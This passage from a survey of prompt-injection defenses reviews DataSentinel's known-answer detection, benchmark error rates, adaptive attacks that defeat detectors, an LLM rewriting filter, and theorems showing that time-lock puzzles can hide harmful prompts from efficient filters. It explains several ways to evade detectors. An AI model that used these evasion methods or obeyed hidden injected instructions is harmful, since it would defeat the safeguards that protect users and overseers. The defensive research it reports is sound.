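| 90% | 80% | −0.33 |

The detector would catch the first injection, and the second would not affect the protected model. The inner step searches for injections like the third, which gets past the detector and also works. The outer step then adjusts *g* so it no longer repeats the key when it reads that text. If the 90% falls to 1%, the score drops from −0.33 to −4.83. The last term of the objective prevents the trivial solution, in which *g* never repeats the key.

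An exact solution would require a search over every possible text, so Liu and colleagues approximated it. They trained on 500 news texts, all with the same task, writing a very short summary. In each round, one example supplied the attacker's task. They searched for one string of tokens that would help this task get past *g* and take over *f* in all the other texts, then updated *g* 500 times on the injected and clean texts. Three rounds took about three hours on one GPU, which would cost about $0.90 to rent.

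### Error rates in the developers' tests

For the main test, Liu and colleagues used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction. Each served both as the user's task and as the attacker's. The test set contained 35,700 injected texts, made with nine kinds of attack, and 700 clean ones. The table compares DataSentinel with other detectors on one of the nine attacks, which was optimized by computer. Its figures are averages over the seven tasks, calculated from the published results.

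| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Known-answer detection, no training | 7% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 87% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, asked whether the text contains an injection | 95% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned as a classifier | 72% | 34% |
| The same classifier, trained against an adapting attacker | 53% | 29% |

The last row suggests that training against an attacker is not enough by itself. An ordinary classifier trained this way still had high error rates, so the secret key must account for much of DataSentinel's advantage. However, all the training texts for these classifiers came from one news collection. The classifiers may have learned to recognize that collection, as the probes in Fomin's study may have learned to recognize theirs.

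The next test used three attacks tailored to known-answer detection. Two were written by hand, and a program optimized the third with full knowledge of both models but not of the key. The injected task was always to classify a text as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues also trained a variant of the detector without the simulated attacker, using only injections of the simplest fixed kind. The table gives the average share of attacks missed, again calculated from their results.

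| Detector | First hand-written attack | Second hand-written attack | Optimized attack, user has a different task | Optimized attack, user has the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 18% | 33% | 93% |
| Trained without the attacker | 10% | 29% | 28% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 87% |

The variant trained without the attacker did worse against the hand-written attacks than the model with no training. It would still have looked good on a fixed benchmark, because its false alarm rate was 4% or less on every task.

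The last column shows DataSentinel's main acknowledged weakness. If an application already judges whether reviews are positive, an attacker can get a favorable verdict by changing the content of the review, without planting an instruction. The detection model then has no injected instruction to follow, so it repeats the key.

### Higher error rates on other texts

Later tests used texts that were less similar to the short, instruction-free ones in the original benchmark. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested DataSentinel on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark with more kinds of attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia and colleagues) tested it on user messages and tool outputs, some of which contained legitimate instructions. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used long papers, résumés, email threads and code changes. The last three rows are averages calculated from the published figures.

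| Test | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.01% | 49% |
| PromptSleuth's benchmark | 5% | 67% |
| User messages, some with legitimate instructions | 49% | 49% |
| Tool outputs, some with legitimate instructions | 14% | 16% |
| Long documents | 82.5% | 3.5% |

The 67% figure in the second row is only rough evidence. Wang and colleagues also report results by difficulty, and DataSentinel missed at most 55% of attacks at any level, so 67% can't be an average of those figures.

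The false alarms are easier to explain, because a missing key shows only that something distracted the model, which may not have been an attack. A legitimate instruction can distract it, and apparently a long document can too. Known-answer detection with no training flagged every clean document in *LongPIBench*. Length also caused false alarms in Prompt Guard 2, a very different detector, which flagged between 41% and 95% of clean documents, depending on their type.

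A detector for planted instructions may also miss attacks with a different aim. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. Many of these attempts simply requested the instructions, without trying to redirect the model.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural flaw in DataSentinel's method, known-answer detection, that neither fine-tuning nor adversarial training can easily fix. *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* (Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz, February 2026) also describes the method as fragile against adaptive attacks. Datta and colleagues tailored an attack to DataSentinel and raised the attack success rate on one task, spam detection, from 0%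 to 100%.

### Why the attacker has the advantage

Fixed benchmarks test a detector against existing attacks, but its security depends on the best attack anyone can find. The developer has to commit to a detector first, and the attacker can then search for its weaknesses.

DataSentinel's inner step tries to find that best attack in advance. If the search were perfect, a low value of the objective would mean that no attack on the training tasks could both escape detection and work. But the search was short and looked for one string to use with every text, so a low value means only that it found no such attack. An attacker with more time or a better method may find one, and the detector will not have been trained on it.

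The same problem affects detectors that work in other ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector tested, with success rates above 90% against several widely used ones.

### How a simple filter scored almost perfectly

Weak benchmarks can hide this problem. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) calls its defenses "firewalls". The main one is a general-purpose language model that reads the user's task and a tool's output, then rewrites the output to remove any injection. It needs no training and used the same short instruction on all four benchmarks. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

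| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, filter | Tasks completed with no attack, no defense | Tasks completed with no attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

The paper's abstract claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the last row contradicts this. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16.3% attack success rate to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

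They attribute the filter's high scores mainly to weak attacks. All 949 of AgentDojo's security tests used the same attack format in this evaluation. A filter that recognizes that format can pass almost every test, so the large number of tests is little evidence of how it would handle another format. In InjecAgent, the supposedly stronger version of the attack worked less often than the plain one on an undefended agent (3.8% against 8.3%), probably because its open demand to ignore earlier instructions made it easier to recognize.

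Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found scoring errors in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench inserts the attacker's tools into the agent's plan even if the agent did not choose them. Without this step, attack success against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Fixing this and some overly strict scoring rules raised the share of tasks an undefended agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

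### Testing in stages

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tested the filter and PromptArmor in three stages, using AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. The first stage uses an existing AgentDojo attack. If that attack fails, the second stage uses seven templates that disguise the instruction as routine information. If those fail too, a language model revises the attack for up to ten rounds, using knowledge of the defense and feedback from it. Each stage's figure is the share of all test cases in which the attack first succeeded at that stage.

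| Defense | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| The filter | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Both defenses did well in the first stage, where the filter had a perfect score. In the later stages, the filter did much better than PromptArmor, a difference that a test ending after the first stage would not have shown. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the filter rewrites the whole output, while PromptArmor has to identify the injection and delete it.

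Only 28% of cases were left for PromptArmor by the third stage, so its low figure there doesn't mean that it resisted revised attacks. The attacker won one in eight of those cases, and one in five of the remaining cases against the filter. More than ten rounds would probably have raised both totals, as longer searches did against DataFilter and Perplexity's browser agent.

The filter is also slow, because it has to write out every tool output. With no attacks, a run of AgentDojo took 1,697 seconds with the filter and 511 without it.

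### What an imperfect filter can still do

Defenders reply that few attackers are as well equipped as the ones in these tests. To get past the filter in the third stage, an attacker had to know which defense was in place, receive feedback on each attempt and pay for a language model to make the revisions. Many real attackers reuse known wording, and a detector can stop much of this reused text. Liu found four small detectors that caught more than half of the injections on each of two agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms.

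A filter also makes a successful attack take more attempts. If it cuts the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 2%, an attacker will need 50 attempts on average instead of five. That may be enough to make a small fraud unprofitable, though probably not the theft of a company's records.

Failed attempts can also warn the operator. If a detector has a 50% chance of flagging each of an attacker's attempts, independently of the others, the chance that it flags at least one of ten is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A reviewer could then suspend the attacker's account or block the website before an attempt succeeds. Investigators can also use the flagged texts to work out what the attacker was trying to do.

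This kind of monitoring requires a low false positive rate, or real warnings will be lost among false ones. It also works only if attackers practice on the operator's system, but anyone can download DataSentinel or Prompt Guard 2, refine an attack in private and send only the version that works.

Adding more detectors does not solve this, since the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* also got past several detectors at once. The paper still describes detectors as a useful but limited part of a defense, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on such defenses without understanding when they work.

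## A proof about filters with less computing power than the model

Adaptive attacks have beaten many detectors, but such tests can't rule out a better detector that would stop them all. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models, no detector that runs much faster than the model can do this. The proof connects the two limits on sanitizers, because the need for speed leaves the detector unable to recognize the attack.

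The paper calls sanitizers "filters" and is about prompts that lead a model to produce harmful output. The argument depends only on a hidden instruction that the model can read and the filter can't, so it should apply equally to prompt injections.

### A message that takes time to read

If a message takes an hour of calculation to unlock, a model with two hours can read it, but a filter with one minute must decide without reading it. If the locked message also looks like ordinary text, the filter can't distinguish the two, so it must pass both or block both.

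Cryptographers call such a message a time-lock puzzle. In a design from 1996, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. The final remainder, r^(2^t) mod *n*, unlocks the message.

With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so the maker can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, so real puzzles use enormous primes. Making *t* a million times larger gives the solver a million times as much work but adds only about 20 squarings for the maker.

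Extra processors don't help the solver, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the puzzle limits sequential steps, not total work. Scanning a document's windows in parallel therefore doesn't help a filter solve the puzzle. A small detector can run far fewer sequential steps than a large model. Prompt Guard 2 makes one pass through 12 layers, while a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs 80,000 layers in sequence.

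### The theorem on prompt filters

The theorem starts with any language model M, which may use about *t* steps of computation per token, and any source G of innocent prompts, provided that G produces enough different ones. It then shows that a modified model M′ and a source G′ of adversarial prompts exist with three properties:

1. When G′ hides a harmful prompt inside an innocent-looking one, M′ responds almost exactly as M would to the harmful prompt.
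2. On prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.
3. No efficient filter can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G, except with a very small advantage.

An efficient filter is one whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε. For a model that uses 10¹² steps, an ε of 0.5 would put the limit near 10⁶ steps, a millionth of the model's computation, while an ε of 0.9 would put it near 6 × 10¹⁰, about a sixteenth. Cryptographers conjecture that nobody can speed up repeated squaring by much, which would put ε close to 1. Even then, the theorem concerns rates of growth, so it doesn't strictly cover a filter that always uses a fixed share of the model's computation, such as one hundredth.

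A filter's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the two kinds of prompt, or |recall − FPR|. Prompts are computationally indistinguishable to a group of filters if every filter in the group has a tiny advantage. If the advantage is at most 0.001, a filter with a 1% FPR catches at most 1.1% of the adversarial prompts, and its AUC is close to 0.5. Neither retraining nor a new threshold can help, because the limit applies to every efficient filter, whatever its training data. (The textbook definition requires the advantage to shrink faster than any power of the puzzle's security parameter, which sets the size of the primes. The main theorem proves a slower decrease.)

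A filter could reject a puzzle sent on its own, because it would look like a strange string of numbers. G′ therefore replaces the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words with numbers that contain the puzzle but look random. The resulting text reads like any other prompt from G. Ball and colleagues designed M′ to recover those numbers and solve the puzzle. The innocent prompts must be varied for this to work, because an application that accepted only ten possible prompts would leave no room to hide the puzzle.

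### The cryptographic assumptions

The main theorem assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes. Decades of experience support this, but nobody has proved it. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), states the result for time-lock puzzles in general. It also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and uses them to make the puzzles look random.

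Two variants of the theorem cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, even if it is no faster than the model. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In one variant, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message for it, and the proof assumes that secure public-key encryption exists. Both variants require a model that someone has built to cooperate with attackers.

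A large quantum computer could break the repeated-squaring puzzle. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles on a problem called learning with errors, which they hope will resist quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026) reports in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic has identified an algorithm that could in theory solve some problems thought to be quantum-resistant, though not the ones that protect today's systems. Goldwasser (2026), a co-author of the filter theorem, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such stress tests make cryptography stronger. If the theorem's assumptions turned out to be false, its proof would fail, but that wouldn't show that a reliable filter exists.

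### Filters that check the answer or edit the prompt

The theorem on prompts doesn't rule out catching the attack later. M′ answers the hidden request in plain form, so a filter that reads the answer could still recognize it as harmful.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which receive both the prompt and the answer. For any model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. By this measure, the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's harmless outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Neither the filter nor the model has access to the measure of harm, which represents what eventually happens in the world. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

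The researchers choose both the model and the measure of harm, so this theorem is about harm that is too hard to foresee. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize, as it is with many injections. For example, if a user asks for a summary and the agent tries to pay a stranger, a check that compares the payment with the user's task can detect the conflict without predicting distant consequences.

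A third theorem covers filters that edit prompts. It relies on watermarks, hidden statistical marks in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then some model and some adversarial prompts can withstand any efficient filter limited to those edits. The formal version again requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key. The theorem doesn't cover a sanitizer that deletes whole sentences unless the watermark can survive those deletions, so it has little bearing on DataFilter or SONAR.

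### Existence and frequency

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it concludes that there will always be a way through, whatever filter a developer builds. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that M′ is a newly constructed wrapper around M, and that the theorem doesn't show that any deployed model is already vulnerable. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often a filter will fail, so a detector could stop nearly every attack an application receives and still be subject to it.

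Ball and colleagues give two reasons to take an artificial model seriously. First, a regulator or customer who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside it, and a single counterexample rules out that guarantee. Second, cryptographic weaknesses often look contrived until someone exploits them. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

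The first reason matters less to a developer who uses one well-tested model and wants to stop ordinary injections. Most of the failures in earlier sections had nothing to do with hard computation. PIGuard, for example, missed plain-English instructions in AgentDojo, and a detector with more suitable training data caught most of them. In the conference version's small experiments, existing filters let through a sizable share of jailbreaks, but that doesn't rule out better filters of the same size.

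### Judging text by its meaning

An older argument applies even when the filter has as much computing power as the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that must judge whether text is permissible by its meaning. When the text describes a program, its meaning includes what the program does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do.

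No filter can always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. The standard proof starts by assuming that such a filter exists. Take any calculation and add a command to delete the files once it finishes. The new program deletes them if and only if the calculation finishes, so the filter's answer would reveal whether it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

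Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They argue that the difficulty remains in practice, as it does for antivirus software. The theorem rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter can still be safe if it blocks every program it can't verify, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

The second result applies to text of limited length. A coded version of a forbidden text gives a reader who knows the code the same information as the original. A filter that checks only the model's output can't determine which codes the reader knows, and any output could be a forbidden text in some code. To be certain, the filter would have to permit everything or nothing. This standard is very strict, since even a weather report could be a coded forbidden text. The result doesn't strictly cover a filter that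 also checks the user's request, which may reveal that the user asked for a code.

In June 2026, NIST announced a third argument, based on Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful, consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) doesn't support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any set of guardrails. The statement it shows to be unprovable is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a given length, and a filter can block the prompt without proving that. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, so any valid theorem must also require the filter to let useful prompts through, as the theorem by Ball and colleagues does. Even without the proof, NIST's practical advice is sound. It recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating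 the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly.

### Stronger filters and access to the model's internals

The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would be useful, because an operator who trusted it could use it in place of the model, and an operator who didn't trust it would have to find a way to make it safe.

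But checking a text and acting on it are different tasks, even for the same model. In Perplexity's tests, models that followed an injection usually flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. Using a second copy of the model as a filter could therefore add protection, though it would roughly double the computation. A cascade would use less, but its first stage is a weak filter, so the theorem applies to it.

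Access to the model's internals changes the problem more, because the theorems treat the model as a closed box, while an activation probe reads the model's own computation. If the model unlocks a hidden message, the probe may be able to detect the result without solving the puzzle itself. It would have to keep reading while the model writes, because the model may unlock the message after it has read the prompt. Anthropic's probe does this, but Google's reads only the prompt.

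None of this proves that probes are secure. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes backdoors that a developer can build into a network and only someone with a secret key can use. A buyer who examines the network may not find them. Ball and colleagues still conclude that government auditors should have access to models' internals, because external tests can't guarantee safety.

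### Limits on what the model may do

An application can also restrict what happens after an attack gets through. Glukhov and colleagues propose access control, which assigns a level of trust to each user, model, tool and file. A tool accepts instructions only from its own level or higher, and a model may not read material from a lower level.

In the email example, the calendar and the model that operates it would have a high level of trust, and a stranger's message a low one. A separate, low-trust model would read the message. That model couldn't move a meeting, whatever the message told it to do, because the calendar would ignore its commands. This protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so it would work equally well against messages that no filter can detect.

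Such a strict system would be of little use if nothing from the message could reach the trusted model, so Glukhov and colleagues let information pass to it through templates that the developer has approved in advance. A template might state only that a named person requests a meeting on a certain date. The low-trust model chooses the template, and ordinary software can fill in and check the name and date. If there are few enough templates, the developer can test the effect of each one.

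An attacker could still send a false meeting request through the template, and the user would have to decide whether to accept it. The assistant would also be much less flexible, because it could act only on requests that the developer had foreseen.
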